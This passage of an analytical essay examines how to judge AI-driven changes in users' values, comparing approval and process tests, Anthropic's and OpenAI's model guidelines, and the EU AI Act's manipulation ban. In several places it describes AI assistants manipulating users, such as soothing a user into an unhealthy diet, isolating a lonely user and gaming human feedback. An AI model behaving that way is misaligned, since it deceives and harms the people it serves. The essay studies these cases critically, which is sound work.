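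Here, other people judge the change, rather than the person's earlier or later self. That helps with Bob, because the people judging his conversion have not all spent months watching his feed. But a graph that records only the values at each end doesn't distinguish Daniel's love of jazz from a love of jazz that Elsa acquired in a cult. People who found religion and people who lost it may also draw arrows in opposite directions, and the graph would then reflect the larger group's view. As with the approval of an app's users, the votes are evidence that a change was good only if people would vote differently when a change was for the worse.

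Edelman and Lowe later joined a larger group that connects this work to the institutions around an AI. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that a user's wish for meaningful connection is reduced to a count of daily active users inside the company, and then to quarterly revenue in the market. Each step loses information about what the user wanted. Even if a chatbot passes a laboratory test of its influence, its owners could therefore still redesign it because lonely users bring in more money.

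The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which would record why someone holds a value and how it relates to their others. A plain ranking can show that a woman now puts her career above her friends, but not whether she thought it over or gave in to pressure at work. A thick model should distinguish a reconsideration she would endorse after further deliberation from a drift caused by pressure or manipulation. This combines a process test with approval on reflection, but it still needs an account of which pressures count and whose reflective judgment to use. The paper's comparison of methods describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

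### What AI companies tell their models

Companies already give their models written rules about influence. Edelman and colleagues are wary of such rules because they can use a word like "autonomy" without settling what it means. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, is long enough to show the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) reported its January 2026 release as a move away from a simple list of rules.

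It contains several standards for influence, which correspond to different tests:

| Standard | Whose verdict matters | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". | The user's, under better conditions and at no stated time | Prior-self or later-self |
| Deception tries to create false beliefs that the person hasn't agreed to, and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. | The user's, before the influence works | Prior-self |
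| Influence is suspect if Claude expects that the person would be upset to learn of it. | The user's, after disclosure | Later-self, applied to the method |
| Influence is suspect if Claude "wouldn’t feel comfortable sharing" it. | The model's | Process |
| Manipulation uses illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". | Nobody's in particular | Process |

Using several standards makes sense because an influence that passes one may fail another. Alice's assistant would probably fail the third. If it expected her to be angry when she learned why it had played down her health, it should have stopped, even if she was content with her new diet.

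But Alice's expected reaction could change as she did. After a year of soothing, she might only shrug at the news, and the assistant could correctly predict that. The standard works best if the assistant predicts how she would have reacted before the soothing began, but the wording doesn't specify this.

The standard about being comfortable has a similar gap, because it relies on the model's own sense of what is acceptable. The model that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so it might have been quite comfortable explaining itself.

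Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", which by itself is close to what Alice's developers trained for. But in the same text, Anthropic asks the model to weigh users' long-term flourishing, and to support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. A companion that sulked when its user went out would clearly fail this standard. It is less clear what a model should do for a user who has thought about it calmly and prefers the chatbot to his friends.

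According to the document, Claude talks with so many people that nudging each of them slightly towards its own views could make a whole society's opinions more alike. Tests of individual approval miss this problem because every user might stay well within a personal cap on drift and approve of the change both before and after it.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object that Anthropic doesn't define its ethical terms, and recommend basing them on human rights law. That would give outsiders a shared text to argue from. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects freedom of thought, including the freedom to change one's religion or belief. This fits the idea that people should be able to change without others forcing them to, but the Declaration doesn't specify when a persuasive chatbot has interfered with that freedom.

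OpenAI puts more weight on users' freedom to direct the system. Its equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), described the assistant as a tool and aimed to "maximize users’ autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says its models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, partly because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It prefers not to train models to decide for themselves which instructions to obey.

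This protects Diana fairly well, since a model that follows instructions should leave her on the couch. It helps Alice less, because maximising her autonomy could mean obeying either her original instruction about unhealthy food or her later orders for it. A system that does what users ask is likely to serve their current values, which matches neither test.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) include clearer principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. Both matter for influence, since teenagers are still forming many of their values and a chatbot that accepts a false premise can entrench it. The list does not mention any change to the general aim of autonomy.

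### What European law forbids

Companies can rewrite their own rules, and users can't easily enforce them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans some kinds of manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

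1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The article combines a process test with a baseline and a requirement of harm. Approval doesn't appear in it, so final Alice's contentment alone would not excuse her assistant.

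The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, the ban applies only when all its conditions are met, including a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about what it is doing and respects the person's autonomy. They also recognise that a system may have learned to manipulate in training, for instance by gaming human feedback, even if its provider intended no harm. This is relevant to Alice's case because her developers never set out to deceive her.

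The third condition requires a comparison with what people would have done otherwise, and evidence about groups can help. Suppose 80 in 1,000 users of an app take out a ruinous loan, compared with 30 in 1,000 similar people who don't use it. If the app deterred nobody from borrowing, it caused about 50 of the 80 loans. If we know nothing else about a borrower, there is a 62.5% chance that he wouldn't have taken out the loan without the app. That is good evidence that the app changes decisions, but someone would still have to show that it did so by manipulation.

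A lasting change of values is harder to fit into this framework. The article doesn't mention values, so changing them matters only if it leads to a decision that causes significant harm. Even if Diana's trainer had manipulated her into caring about fitness, the change probably wouldn't have caused her such harm. Bob's new beliefs are not enough either, unless they lead him to make a harmful decision, such as refusing medical treatment. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but Bob's loneliness would not obviously qualify.

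Alice has a better claim because her diet may damage her health, and the Act's preamble includes harms that build up over time. But the Act also requires that the system impair her ability to make an informed decision. The assistant did this if it misled her about fast food. If she knows the risks and has come to care less about them, she can still weigh the facts, and her order for a burger follows from her values. Her lawyers would then have to argue that the assistant impaired her ability earlier, while it was changing what she cared about, and that the burgers are the result. The Act's wording allows this argument, but it fits a single bad decision better than a gradual change in someone's values.

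The user of the companion app would have an even harder case. He can't point to a decision to give up his friends, because he only agreed to small steps. If losing them has harmed him, he or someone who used to know him would also have to notice the harm.
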